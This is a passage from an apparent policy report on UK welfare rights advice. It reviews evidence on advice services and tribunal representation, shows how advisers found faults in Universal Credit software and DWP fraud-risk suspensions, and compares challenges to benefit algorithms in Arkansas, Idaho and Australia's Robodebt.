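| Advice in GP surgeries, 2015–16 | 278 clients | Average of £2,689 over eight months | Yes, not randomised |

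Some of the spread reflects who the services were for. People with cancer often qualify for disability benefits and may not have thought of claiming them, while many fairly healthy pensioners already get everything they are due. A service that looks for people when their circumstances change will therefore find more money per visit than one that works through a list of patients, regardless of how skilled its advisers are.

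The last study in the table also reported £15 in extra income for clients for every £1 that funders spent. Citizens Advice claimed a return of £20.57 per £1 for 2015–16, but only £10.97 of that was money for clients. Another £8.08 was estimated wider economic and social benefits, including benefits to its own volunteers. These ratios are useful for comparing a service with its own past performance, but much less useful for deciding whether advice is a better use of £1 than something else.

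The evidence on health is more encouraging outside the trial. Young and Bates (2022), in *Maximising the health impacts of free advice services in the UK*, reviewed 13 UK evaluations from 2010 to 2020 and found that mental health and stress generally improved after advice. Results on general wellbeing were less consistent in the stronger studies. They could not combine the income figures because services calculated them differently and reported totals from £92,000 to £6.7 million.

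Twenty years after Adams and colleagues, the gap in the financial evidence remains. Newstead, Jesurasa and colleagues (2026), in *Financial well-being advice delivered within the context of social prescribing*, reviewed 28 articles on services that refer patients to non-medical help, and noted that surprisingly few had collected data on clients' finances. They also found that where specialist advisers were scarce, the general staff who were meant to refer patients onwards ended up dealing with benefits and debt themselves, and often felt that they lacked the expertise. This matters for any plan to extend advisers' work.

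### Representation at tribunals

Advisers' success rates at appeal, which they often quote as proof of what they achieve, need to be compared with the rate for all appellants. That rate is already high, at 67% for PIP hearings in April to June 2026 and somewhere below 60% for the other benefits combined. An adviser who wins 70% of PIP hearings does only slightly better than the average, which includes appellants with no representative.

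The classic British study is *The Effectiveness of Representation at Tribunals* (1989), which the Lord Chancellor's Department commissioned from Hazel Genn and Yvette Genn. They examined four kinds of tribunal and adjusted statistically for observable differences between cases. They estimated that a skilled representative raised the chance of success in social security appeals from 30% to 48%. Campaigners for legal aid have relied on that result ever since.

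In the late 2000s, Michael Adler of the University of Edinburgh reported a much smaller gap in success rates between represented and unrepresented appellants than earlier research had found. People who took advice before the hearing and then spoke for themselves did nearly as well as those with a representative. One explanation is that tribunal panels had become more active in questioning appellants and drawing out their case, which had been part of the representative's job. If Adler is right, much of an adviser's value comes before the hearing, in working out which points are in dispute and what evidence would settle them.

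Both studies compared people who had found a representative with people who had not, and statistical adjustment can allow only for differences that somebody recorded. In a US study published in 2012, James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak used a lottery to decide which people in disputes over unemployment benefits were offered help from Harvard law students. The offer had no clear effect on whether claimants won, and it delayed the decisions in their cases. Many people who did not get the offer found a representative elsewhere, much as the control group in North East England could, so the study measured the effect of one service's offer, not the effect of having help compared with having none.

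Selection can produce a large gap in success rates even if representation does nothing. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 appellants, half have strong cases that win 80% of the time and half have weak cases that win 20% of the time, with or without help. Advisers have time for 250 of them and take 200 strong cases and 50 weak ones. Their clients win 170 appeals (68%), while the other 750 appellants win 330 (44%). This 24-point gap is wider than the one the Genns estimated, and it comes entirely from the choice of cases.

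Advisers' choices can also lower their success rates. A service that prioritises people who are very ill or whose cases are legally difficult will have a lower success rate than one that takes the people most likely to win. When an adviser persuades the DWP to correct an obvious mistake at mandatory reconsideration, a case that would have won never reaches the tribunal and is not counted in its figures. Publishing success rates by adviser would reward services for turning away doubtful cases, including some that would have won.

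### People who never appeal

Success rates also leave out claimants who gave up, and advice may make the most difference to them. JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council say that challenging a decision is daunting and stressful, and that many claimants abandon the process. In July 2026, an interim report from the Timms Review, the government's review of PIP, also recorded that some people drop out because of the stress and that others struggle to pay for things while they wait for a hearing.

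Suppose the DWP wrongly refuses 100 people, 10 of them appeal, and 6 win. If advice persuades another 10 to appeal and 6 of those win, the success rate is still 60%, but twice as many people get their money. Citizens Advice says it helped more than 50,000 people challenge or appeal a PIP decision in one year. The number who would have challenged the decision anyway matters more than the number who won, but nobody seems to have measured it.

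### What a high overturn rate means

Tribunals change three in five of the DWP decisions they hear, which suggests to most people that the DWP is making bad decisions. Policy Exchange's *Lapse of Judgment?* (2025), a report by the former government adviser Jean-André Prager, puts much of the blame on the appeals system. Prager argues that appeals have become a second assessment, in which claimants bring new evidence and the panel decides again whether they qualify. In Prager's view, this leaves the DWP with little incentive to get the first decision right, because the Ministry of Justice runs the tribunals and the Treasury pays for the resulting awards. Prager wants tribunals to go back to judging whether the original decision was correct on the evidence the DWP had.

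Prager also objects to the Upper Tribunal's role, arguing that its rulings have widened entitlement to PIP and that Parliament has failed to respond. The report recommends that the tribunal be able to delay the effect of a ruling for six months, so that Parliament has to accept or reject it. It also recommends that ministers redraft the test for planning and following journeys, which CPAG's worked case depended on. Prager would object to some rulings that an adviser would call a success for everyone in the same position.

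Some of the evidence for the usual reply, that the overturn rate shows how poor the first decisions are, is weaker than it sounds. The Campaign for Disability Justice's *The Timms Review* (2026) states that over a quarter of PIP decisions that are checked are wrong, and links to the official figures on mandatory reconsideration. Those figures cover decisions that claimants chose to dispute, so the proportion of all decisions that are wrong could be much lower. It could also be higher than a quarter among claimants who never ask for a reconsideration, if they are the ones least able to explain their difficulties on a form.

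Prager agrees with the other side that the DWP has weak incentives to decide accurately, that its decisions are often opaque, and that it does not learn properly from the ones that tribunals change. They disagree about what a successful appeal proves, and CPAG's case shows why that is hard to settle. The partner's letter about the claimant's driving was new evidence, as Prager would point out, but an assessor could have learned the same thing by asking.

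It would help to record, for every overturned decision, whether the panel saw new documents, heard something from the claimant that the assessor had not asked about, or read the same papers differently. If most reversals were of the last two kinds, it would be hard to blame the appeals process for them. The overturn rate at hearings also leaves out some of the DWP's plainest mistakes, because it excludes "lapsed" appeals, in which the department changes the decision in the claimant's favour before the hearing.

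Prager's proposal would have a large effect on advisers. Many claimants first look for help after a refusal, when they have already submitted an incomplete form. If a tribunal could consider only what the DWP had at the time, advisers could do much less for them. Free services would have to reach people before they claimed, which would be difficult with so little capacity.

The final report of the Timms Review, which the DWP published on 24 November 2026, also favours earlier help, but its published summaries do not mention the restriction on appeals. According to the Campaign for Disability Justice, it recommends that people should be able to get help with a PIP application from an independent person, such as someone at a charity, and that the DWP should examine its mistakes and try not to repeat them. The Timms Review (2026) had set out similar ideas in September, including an advocacy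 service for people who struggle to describe the effects of their condition, and a framework for how the DWP makes decisions and how they are appealed and corrected. The government has yet to decide which proposals to adopt, who would pay for the advocates and how independent they would be. The proposals concern PIP claims and would not give claimants a right to help with the software used for Universal Credit.

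### Carrying the evidence over to software

None of these studies tested advice about an automated system. The closest match is an error in a Universal Credit payment, which an adviser can often trace and get corrected. Checking for such errors would probably produce the same mixture of results, with nothing to find for most people and a substantial sum for a few.

Much of the money in the studies came from benefits that people had never claimed, so the findings don't transfer directly to a fraud-scoring model. A claimant whom the Universal Credit Advances model wrongly refers may lose time and sleep but no entitlement. Because an advance is a loan, a study of income gains would record roughly zero for an adviser who got a refused advance paid the same day, even though that help is valuable. A fair evaluation would have to count days of delay and mistaken refusals.

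The tribunal research does not transfer easily either. Adler's well-prepared appellants could manage without a representative partly because a panel asked them the right questions. Nobody asks those questions of a claimant referred by a model. A self-help guide might still be worth writing, but Adler's findings are not evidence that it would work.

The methods of the North East trial could also fail to detect the benefit of an audit. When an adviser helps one pensioner to claim, only that household gains. If an audit found that a model referred older claimants too often and the DWP corrected it, every older claimant would gain, including those in the control group. A trial that randomised individuals would then show no difference between the groups, even though the audit had worked. A better test would compare how often the model wrongly referred older claimants before and after the correction,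 but this would require figures that the DWP holds and does not routinely publish.

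## How have UK advisers found faults in automated benefit systems?

UK advisers have found faults in benefit software without seeing its code. They compare what the software paid a claimant with what the regulations require, then ask whether other advisers have had similar cases. This has exposed several faults in Universal Credit, although the DWP has been slow to correct some of them. The method has worked much less well on software that only picks out suspicious claims, because there are no public rules for which claims it should pick.

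### A missing payment for carers

CPAG's Early Warning System collects cases from advisers who think something has gone wrong for a client. CPAG's *You reap what you code* (Mears and Howes, 2023) draws on these cases, interviews with claimants and advisers, and the DWP's answers to freedom of information requests. One fault it describes, the missing carer element, first appeared as an odd case and eventually drew a reply from a minister.

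Universal Credit includes a carer element, worth about £163 a month in 2020, for people who regularly care for someone severely disabled. Many of them also receive carer's allowance, a separate benefit. The software finds the carer's allowance in the DWP's records and deducts it from Universal Credit pound for pound. An award of carer's allowance also proves that someone qualifies for the carer element, but the software did not add the element unless the claimant separately reported being a carer.

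A claimant is unlikely to spot this. If carer's allowance brings in £290 a month and Universal Credit falls by £290, the household's income stays the same, and the payment statement does not list elements the claimant might be missing. An adviser can spot it in an ordinary benefit check. One adviser told the researchers it took nine months to win a mandatory reconsideration for a client in this position.

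Other advisers saw the same problem. In August 2022 one reported a couple with a disabled five-year-old who were missing both the carer element and the extra amount for a disabled child. The DWP was also recovering an overpayment from them because of the carer's allowance. That November another described "a worrying lot" of clients without the carer element over the previous couple of months. These reports made it unlikely that one clerk's mistake was the cause.

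Checking the regulations then revealed a further error. Claimants who are late to report a change that would increase their payment normally lose the increase for the earlier months. But if the change is a new award of carer's allowance or a disability benefit, the increase should be backdated to the start of that award, whenever the claimant reports it. Advisers sent in many cases in which the DWP had refused to do this. One carer had received carer's allowance since January 2021, but the DWP added the carer element only in January 2023, when a member of staff noticed that it was missing, and refused to backdate it. At the 2020 rate, that carer lost about £3,900.

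In July 2021, the DWP told advice organisations that no technical fault was causing wrong dates and that staff had guidance. Mears and Howes tested this against a list of the tasks that the system presents to staff, which the DWP had released under freedom of information law. To ask a decision maker to change an award from an earlier date, staff used a task labelled "late reporting of a change". The task had no option for a new award of another benefit, and the DWP confirmed in April 2023 that staff would choose "other reason" and type an explanation. A decision maker who opens a task about late reporting will naturally ask why the claimant was late, which is the wrong legal question. Mears and Howes suggest that this explains some of the errors. Their explanation is plausible, but only the DWP could check it, by comparing decisions made with and without the label.

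CPAG also raised the missing element with ministers. In June 2022 Chloe Smith, then Minister for Disabled People, replied that the DWP had been looking at automating the element for a while but that there was "no quick solution". The DWP consulted advice organisations that October. The element was still missing from some awards when CPAG published its study in June 2023, about 18 months after the adviser with the nine-month case described the problem to the researchers.

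### Finding out who made the mistake

Comparing a payment with the regulations can show that it is wrong but may not show why. For example, one adviser reported two students whose loans the DWP had spread over the wrong number of months, 12 instead of 11 for one and eight instead of nine for the other. In the first case, the DWP had also left out a monthly allowance of £110 and counted money it should have ignored, so the student was losing £545 a month.

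Staff calculate the student's income themselves, although the mistake looks like a programming error. The software only creates a task telling them to do it. CPAG learned this from an internal guide released in response to an information request. When CPAG had asked the DWP which parts of the calculation staff still did by hand, the reply did not include student income. An adviser who relied on that reply would have demanded a change to the software, when staff probably needed training and a better form.

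Wages are harder to trace because the data pass through three organisations: the employer, HMRC and the DWP. One claimant waited two months for a first payment because the system had recorded £2,555 in wages they never received. The former employer confirmed that the claimant was no longer on the payroll. Advisers told CPAG that the error is often a mistyped figure or date in the employer's report, and one had seen an employer enter a worker's pay for the year to date as the pay for a single month. Sometimes nobody could explain the figure. Casework can show that the DWP used the wrong wages, but an outsider would need records from all three organisations to find out where the figure came from.

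Sometimes the DWP admits that its software is at fault. Advisers found that if one child in a family lacked evidence, such as proof of being in education, the system withheld payments for all the children. One family with four children lost about £1,500 a month for three months over a message about one child's disability benefit. The DWP told CPAG that staff could verify only the whole list of children at once, and called this a "design issue rather than a policy or legal decision". Its workaround was to add the other children first and the unverified child later. That works only if staff and claimants know about it, and CPAG kept receiving cases where they apparently did not.

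In some cases that CPAG examined, staff could override a wrong calculation for only one month at a time, so they had to set themselves a reminder and correct it again the next month.

### "Claim closure" and the law it hides

A claimant whose Universal Credit stops may see a notice saying that the DWP has closed their claim, with a one-line reason. Social security law does not provide for closing a claim. A claim legally ceases to exist once the DWP has decided it, and a successful claimant then has an award, which the DWP can end only in certain ways. CPAG found that staff used "closure" for five different legal mechanisms.

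| What "closure" may mean | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Refusing a claim because the person does not qualify | The DWP can do this at once, for instance if someone fails the residence rules |
| Refusing a claim because the person missed a step, such as an interview | A missed step is not enough on its own, and the DWP must decide entitlement on the evidence it has |
| Ending an award because the person no longer qualifies | A relevant change, such as an inheritance that takes savings above £16,000 |
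| Ending an award because the person did not send information | A proper request first, and more than a month without the information |
| Cancelling an award from the start | Any ground within a month, but later only an official error or a mistake about the facts |

The differences matter when an adviser is looking for grounds to challenge the decision. If the DWP stops someone's money because they did not send proof of identity, the adviser should ask whether the request said exactly what the DWP wanted, gave 14 days, and explained that the claimant could ask for longer or show that the document did not exist. If the request did not do all of this, the later decision to end the award is unlawful, even if the claimant never replied. An adviser cannot tell from the word "closed" that any of this is worth checking. One adviser thought it meant the DWP had only suspended the award.

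CPAG asked the DWP for the wording of its evidence requests, and the example it received did not mention the extension or the option of showing that the evidence did not exist. This is stronger evidence than many similar cases because, if the DWP sends everyone the same notice, a legal defect in it affects them all. The DWP called the wording an illustrative example, so an auditor would still need to find out how many claimants received that version.

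Anyone could have found another error in the closure notices by checking a calendar. One decision dated 20 July 2022 gave the claimant until 19 August to ask for a reconsideration, but the law allowed until 20 August. CPAG thought that the system had probably generated the date automatically. Another notice that CPAG reproduced, dated 16 August 2021, gives a deadline of 15 September, which is also a day short and makes a software error more likely. A claimant who reads the notice on the last day the law allows may wrongly decide that it is too late to ask.

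Judges had objected to the term "closure" for years before Universal Credit, so software did not create the problem. In a 2020 appeal, an Upper Tribunal judge called case closure "jurisprudentially highly suspect", and the DWP's representative conceded that working out what a closure meant took "informed inference (or desperate guesswork)". The department later added a note to its staff guidance that closure legally meant the termination of an award, but this is true of only some of the five mechanisms. Staff continued to choose a reason for closure from a drop-down menu, without being asked which legal power they were using.

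The system also froze the claimant's online journal after closing a claim, so they could no longer use it to write to the DWP. The DWP said this was because the claimant no longer had a case manager to read the messages. One adviser described a woman in a refuge during the pandemic who had no printer for the reconsideration form. The adviser threatened judicial review, and the DWP resolved the case almost immediately. The DWP was still freezing journals when CPAG published its study two years later.

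### Payment statements that change afterwards

Universal Credit keeps a statement for each month's payment in the claimant's online account, which advisers generally prefer to the old paper letters. But when the DWP changes a past decision, the system replaces the original statement with one showing what the claimant should have received, as if the DWP had paid it all along.

Mears and Howes include an exchange between a claimant and an adviser who were looking at statements for the same month. The claimant's screen showed £860 for housing, but the adviser's saved copy of the original statement showed £780. The only sign of the change was a new date under the heading about mistakes and appeals, which the claimant has to click to open.

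This can make a wrong decision very hard to challenge. In 2021 an adviser on the rightsnet forum described a client whom the DWP was pursuing for an overpayment. Staff insisted the client had received the carer element because the payment screen showed it, and the client had to produce bank statements to prove otherwise. The DWP might also send rewritten statements to a tribunal as evidence of its original decision.

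The DWP holds the comparison that claimants need. One claimant requested their personal data and received records that included a staff screen showing, for each month, every element before and after the recalculation in two columns. But the letter to a claimant usually gives only the total owed and a few words of explanation. One such letter attributed a £1,457.06 overpayment to housing, children, take-home pay, other benefits and advances, which cover most of the calculation.

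In September 2022 the DWP said that letting claimants see both versions would need complex work and that its designers would consider improvements in order of priority. Since CPAG's first report on the subject in 2019, the DWP had added a much clearer explanation of housing costs to the statements, but it had not adopted the charity's suggested wording on appeal rights. A parliamentary group discussed the CPAG study in March 2024, with staff from the Equality and Human Rights Commission and several charities present (Bingham Centre, 2024).

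### Two paydays in one month

The carer element was missing because the software did not do what the regulations required. In the Johnson case, the fault was in the regulations, so checking the payment against them would not have revealed it.

Universal Credit counts wages in the monthly assessment period in which the employer reports paying them. This causes problems when payday is close to the boundary between two periods. For example, a hypothetical single parent earns £1,000 a month after tax and is paid on the 28th, the same day each assessment period begins. When 28 September falls on a Sunday, the employer pays on Friday the 26th, so that wage counts towards the same period as August's, and the next period has no wages.

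The table uses rates from CPAG's 2023 study. A parent who got help with housing costs could earn £379 a month before their Universal Credit fell, and each further pound reduced the payment by 55p. The parent's maximum award is £1,400.

| Assessment period | Wages if paid on the 28th | Universal Credit | Wages if paid on the 26th | Universal Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August to 27 September | £1,000 | £1,058.45 | £2,000 | £508.45 |
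| 28 September to 27 October | £1,000 | £1,058.45 | £0 | £1,400.00 |
| Total | £2,000 | £2,116.90 | £2,000 | £1,908.45 |

The parent has earned the same amount but loses £208.45, which is 55% of the £379 allowance left unused in the month without wages. The payment also swings from £508 to £1,400 while the rent stays the same.

Four working single mothers challenged the rule. They noticed the problem because their money kept changing, and between them they had fallen into rent arrears, run up overdraft charges and relied on food banks. One turned down a promotion. Another felt her only way out was to leave her job and look for one with a different payday. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal held that counting both wages in one period for people paid monthly was so irrational as to be unlawful, and left the DWP to choose a remedy.

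Later that year, the DWP changed the regulations so that staff could move one of the two wages into a different assessment period, but only for people paid monthly. At first staff moved the wages by hand, and only for claimants who asked, although the DWP did not tell claimants that they could ask. In August 2021, about 14 months after the judgment, the DWP introduced software that looked for two monthly wages in one period and created a task for a case manager to correct them. The DWP had planned to automate the whole correction but found that a quarter of cases were not straightforward.

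CPAG thinks this solved the problem for most people affected, but advisers continued to report failures, including a claimant who lost all their Universal Credit for a month on four separate occasions. When CPAG took one case to the DWP, it learned that the software had not created the task because the claimant had been paid two wages in one period before, which meant a repeat was no longer classed as unusual. The fix could therefore miss the people whose paydays clashed most often. The Court of Appeal had pointed out that these clashes were "entirely predictable", since anyone can look up which paydays will fall on a weekend.

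In Johnson, a ruling for four people changed the rule for everyone with monthly pay. Advisers have to keep sending in cases afterwards because the judges decided what the law required but did not test whether the DWP's software would apply it.

### The Risk Review Team

The DWP set up the Risk Review Team in May 2020 after it relaxed its checks during the pandemic and organised criminals tried to take advantage. The team acted on benefit claims rated a high fraud risk by the Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service, the DWP unit that writes data matching rules. By 17 February 2022, the team had suspended 174,000 claims and lifted 5,346 of the suspensions, according to Stevens in *Risky business*, an April 2022 article for advisers.

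Kate Osamor, the MP for Edmonton, gave the first public account of a pattern in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2022). She said constituents had begun contacting her office in October 2021, about 17 months after the team started work. Eventually 29 did so, all of them Bulgarian. One had been without Universal Credit for 11 months and received no compensation when payments resumed.

Advisers noticed individual cases but did not always understand them. In *UC risk reviews*, a discussion on the rightsnet forum, an adviser asked about a client whose payments had stopped the previous October because of a "risk review", a term the adviser had never heard. Another adviser recognised it and said it was extremely difficult to find out why the risk review team had a case.

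Advisers could not use their usual method here. With the carer element, the adviser could point to the rule in the regulations that the software had missed, but the DWP had not published its criteria for rating a claim as high risk, and it had more than 600 matching rules by March 2022. The DWP said that nationality was not a factor in the scores. However, the team that suspended the claims did not record demographic data on them, so the DWP could not say how many of the claimants were Bulgarian. Osamor's 29 cases are a good reason to investigate, but they came from one constituency office, so they are a poor basis for an estimate.

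The IMA's August 2026 decision does not settle the matter. The file's title mentions risk reviews and suspensions, but its summary describes concerns about Universal Credit advances.

The DWP had a serious defence. The minister told the same debate that an organised attack in May 2020 had led the department to suspend thousands of claims, and that this had kept £1.9 billion from criminals (Parallel Parliament, 2022). If gangs had invented most of the claimants, most of the suspended claims would probably have stayed suspended, because nobody would have come forward to prove their identity.

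The later figures fit that explanation, but the cases that were not reinstated may also include genuine claimants. By 11 February 2023 the team had suspended 188,119 cases, according to an answer published by Parallel Parliament. It had reinstated 7,221 of them, or just under 4%. Another 71,496 were closed and 109,402 were still suspended. The DWP might therefore have been right about 96% of the time, but a genuine claimant who did not understand the message, could not get through on the phone or gave up would also be counted as closed or suspended. The answer did not specify the type of closure. The 7,221 reinstatements are best read as a minimum for the number of genuine claimants who temporarily lost their payments.

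The DWP could not provide two figures that would have helped to separate criminals from people who gave up. In May 2023 a minister told Parliament that it would cost too much to find out how many suspended claimants had since been convicted of fraud. In June the DWP gave Parliament the same reason for not providing the average length of a suspension. The minister also said in May that 108,362 cases were still suspended. That was only 1,040 fewer than three months earlier, and at that rate the DWP would have needed another 26 years to deal with the rest.

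The case of one CPAG client shows how a genuine claimant could remain in those figures. The DWP suspended the client's payments because it doubted their right to live in the UK during an earlier period, although they had settled status by then. It took six weeks to ask for any information. The client replied within days, attended appointments, involved their MP and asked for an update more than 30 times, but was still waiting after six months. Claimants cannot appeal against a suspension, so the only legal remedy was judicial review.

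In August 2024 the Public Law Project (2024) published a letter threatening legal action on behalf of the Work Rights Centre, a charity. It argued that the number of suspensions suggested that caseworkers were not meaningfully involved in them. The first 174,000 suspensions work out at about 8,300 a month. Whether staff could have considered each one properly depends on how many staff there were and how long they spent on a case, which the DWP would know. The minister's account of thousands of suspensions after one attack suggests that the department sometimes acted on claims in batches. This may have been reasonable in an emergency, but it is harder to justify for someone who has already sent in their documents.

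### Child benefit and incomplete travel records

Child benefit claimants could more easily show that a data match was wrong. In 2025 HMRC, which pays the benefit, compared claims with Home Office travel records to find parents who had moved abroad. It stopped payments to about 23,500 families who seemed to have left the country and not returned. But some families in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast on holiday and come home through Dublin. There are no routine passport checks at the land border, so the records showed them leaving but not coming back.

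Parents noticed the fault first, because HMRC's letters described a journey they remembered differently, and many could prove that they lived in the UK. Journalists reported their cases that autumn. HMRC apologised within weeks and agreed to check payroll records and contact parents before stopping payments. The National Audit Office examined the episode in June 2026.

The correction came much faster than for the Risk Review Team, although both systems had stopped payments before establishing the facts. This was probably mainly because parents knew what HMRC believed about them. A parent who is told "You left on this date and did not return" can disprove it with a payslip or a letter from a school, but a claimant whom the DWP has only rated as high risk does not know what to disprove.

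### Studying the reviews themselves

The Early Warning System depends on claimants reaching an adviser and advisers having time to write up the case. Researchers at York Law School instead chose one process, Targeted Case Reviews, and interviewed people who had been through it. In these reviews, agents check Universal Credit claims selected mostly by rules. The DWP hopes the reviews will save £13.6 billion by March 2030.

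In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and compared their experiences with the law and the DWP's procedures. They call it the first empirical study of the scheme and conclude that the scheme raises significant questions about how the DWP can keep the process fair, a particular concern because similar programmes in other countries have led to systemic failures. The 22 interviews can show how a review goes wrong but not how often, and claimants cannot say which rule selected them.

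The Legal Education Foundation funded York Law School's two-year project with the Welfare Benefits Unit. The project's final report, *Millions Reviewed*, is about making the review process fairer. An individual adviser could not easily have done this work, which needed funding and someone whose job wasn't answering calls. The researchers benefited from working with a partner that already trains advisers and can share the findings with people facing a review.

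## What happened when advocates in other countries challenged such systems?

Advocates in the United States, Australia and the Netherlands have forced governments to withdraw benefit software, repay claimants or change their procedures. In each of the five cases here, people outside government noticed the fault before officials admitted it. Advocates' access to the systems varied widely. Lawyers suing Idaho had the complete formula within weeks of filing, while Dutch parents received files with blacked-out pages.

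### Arkansas: care hours set by computer

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and is run by the states. In Arkansas it pays carers to help disabled and older people at home with tasks such as washing, eating and getting out of bed. Until 2013 a state nurse asked each person roughly 30 questions and decided how many hours of care they should get. The state then introduced a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but the nurse still decided. In January 2016 the state replaced the nurse's decision with an algorithm that used the answers to put each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

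The state had a reasonable argument for the change, because two nurses could give different hours to people with the same needs. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, a press article on the website of IHPI, a University of Michigan research institute, quotes a spokesperson who called the new assessment "much more objective". Claimants replied that nobody had produced evidence of favouritism by nurses.

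Claimants noticed the problem because their carers' hours fell. Within about a year, around 100 of them contacted Legal Aid of Arkansas, which gives free legal help. *ARChoices*, the organisation's guide for claimants, says most had been getting at least 40 hours of care a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of people on the ARChoices care programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. Others gained hours, but the state published nothing on the size of the gains or losses.

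The lawyers learned how the system worked by suing. The director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. The department admitted that it had lost the data used to set each group's hours. In a federal trial, the department's software and the founder of the grouping system produced different results for the same client. The litigation also uncovered a mistake that a claimant could not have found in a decision letter. The Markup (2020) reports that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people.

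The courts ruled against the state on other grounds. In November 2016 a federal judge held that the department had not given people adequate notice of the change in how it set their hours (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, 2016). Seven claimants then sued in state court. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours and ruled that they did not have to use up the department's internal appeals first (Justia, case summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). In May 2018 the trial judge barred the algorithm altogether because the department had not given the public proper notice before adopting it (Associated Press, 2018).

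When a court strikes down a formula for lack of public notice, the state can adopt the same formula again through the proper procedure. Arkansas issued an emergency rule, and the trial judge held the department in contempt. The state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding. The chief justice dissented, writing that the department appeared to have "circumvented" the earlier order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

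Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led the cases, gives much of the credit to work outside court. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, De Liban describes workshops around the state, videos of clients' lives that at least 30,000 people saw, and press coverage that pushed the state to correct errors in the algorithm. The claimants' guide is the most useful part for anyone thinking of copying this work. It suggests that claimants who got no clear explanation of a cut start the hearing by asking the officer to dismiss it for that reason. A claimant could make this argument without understanding the 16-page algorithm.

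Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who develops such assessment systems, thinks Arkansas introduced its system badly. Fries had advised states to leave existing claimants on their old hours or adjust them gradually. But Fries does not accept that ordinary people must be able to follow the formula, and told a journalist, "My washing machine isn't simple." That is a fair point about complexity in general, but a claimant who gets 30 hours of care cannot tell from the result that the software ignored their cerebral palsy, as they could tell if a washing machine left their clothes dirty.

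Arkansas replaced the algorithm in 2019 with a simpler system. The second part of *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, which covers 2019 to 2023, says that the new system found 30% of people on the programme entirely ineligible, and that many lost their care before they could appeal. Three disabled people sued. The state settled for $460,000 and promised changes, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

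### Idaho: a formula in hidden cells

Idaho's Medicaid programme gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for support in their own homes. An assessor scores each person on two questionnaires, and software uses the scores to set the budget. When some budgets dropped sharply, people asked Ritchie Eppink, then a legal aid lawyer, for help. One of them, Matthew S., had his budget cut from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor had noted that cutting services would reduce his independence and skills.

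Eppink wrote to ask how the state had worked out the figures. The state refused to explain because the system was a "trade secret", Eppink told a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023). Thirteen people sued in 2012, and within a few weeks the federal court ordered the state to disclose how the system worked. The state had been withholding a set of formulas in the hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet. The court also let anyone in the programme have a copy on request.

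The formulas did not explain the cuts. Officials had used statistical software to predict each person's future spending from their assessment scores and past spending. When they re-ran the model, budgets fell. The lawyers questioned the officials under oath about why some people had lost so much, and each official named a colleague who might know, until the lawyers were referred back to someone they had already questioned.

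The lawyers hired a statistician, a specialist in allocating Medicaid money and an expert on developmental disability. The experts found that more than two-thirds of the records behind the formulas were wrong, incomplete, implausible or inconsistent with the department's other systems, and that one of Idaho's most populous regions was under-represented. Department staff had brainstormed the questions in one of the questionnaires and had never tested whether it measured what it should. An outsider with only the spreadsheet would have missed these faults, because they were in how the department had built the formula.

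In March 2016 the court ruled that the formulas were so unreliable that they violated the constitutional right to due process, or fair procedure. It found that the formulas would never produce an adequate budget for about 15% of people. Staff who reviewed budgets by hand had raised more than 60% of them, but had no written criteria for doing so. Reaching a settlement took over $40,000 in expert fees and more than 2,000 hours of lawyers' and paralegals' time, about a year's work for one person.

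Idaho still had to build a replacement, with a target of 2019. It chose an assessment whose publisher refused to let claimants read the user's manual, although the publisher sold it online for $130. The court sided with the claimants, the publisher withdrew, and the department had to start again. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), issued on 31 March, held the department in civil contempt for missing its deadline by almost three years. The judge accepted that the department had made serious efforts, and called its defence of substantial compliance "a close call". The department had been willing to share the manual, but it had made the mistake of basing public decisions on an assessment that a private company could withdraw.

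Idaho has since adopted something close to welfare rights advice. The 2016 ruling required the department to find each person a "suitable representative" before confirming a cut. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says that Medicaid will train and pay participants' existing support brokers and service coordinators to help with budget appeals. Most of these helpers are not lawyers, and the budget figures they help people contest are produced by software. But a UK adviser would object to the department that sets the budget also training and paying them.

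### Australia: one worker's Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme that recovered supposed overpayments of benefits. From 2015 the government compared the yearly income that employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income that claimants had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency. Claimants often needed payslips from years earlier to explain a difference between the two. If they could not explain it, the system divided the income reported by employers evenly across the period and charged them for the supposed overpayment.

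A hypothetical casual worker stays on one company's payroll all year. They earn A$1,500 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights and claim no benefits. Then the shifts stop, and for the next 13 fortnights they receive a benefit of A$530 a fortnight and correctly report no earnings. The system spreads their yearly income of A$19,500 over 26 fortnights.

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
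|---|---|---|
| Actual pay per fortnight | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | A$0 | A$530 |
| Pay the system assumed | A$750 | A$750 |
| Benefit reduction for that pay | None, as there was no claim | A$372.60 |

The reduction comes from an income test much like the one in force in 2016. The test exempted the first A$104 of pay, then reduced the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar up to A$254 and 60 cents for each dollar above that. Pay of A$750 therefore reduces the benefit by A$75 plus A$297.60, or A$372.60. Over 13 fortnights the alleged debt is A$4,843.80, although the worker owes nothing. A 10% recovery fee, which the government often added, would bring it to about A$5,328. Robodebt calculated debts from wages that nobody had paid, unlike the software in Johnson, the UK case about paydays, which counted real wages in the wrong month.

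From late 2016, community legal centres and the press received many complaints. An adviser could often recognise income averaging without seeing any code, because the debt calculation listed the same earnings fortnight after fortnight. The centres helped people find old payslips and challenge their debts, and their national network took the cases to a parliamentary inquiry. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. Other claimants also won, but the tribunal's decisions at that level were private and did not bind the government in other cases. The government did not appeal and continued the practice.

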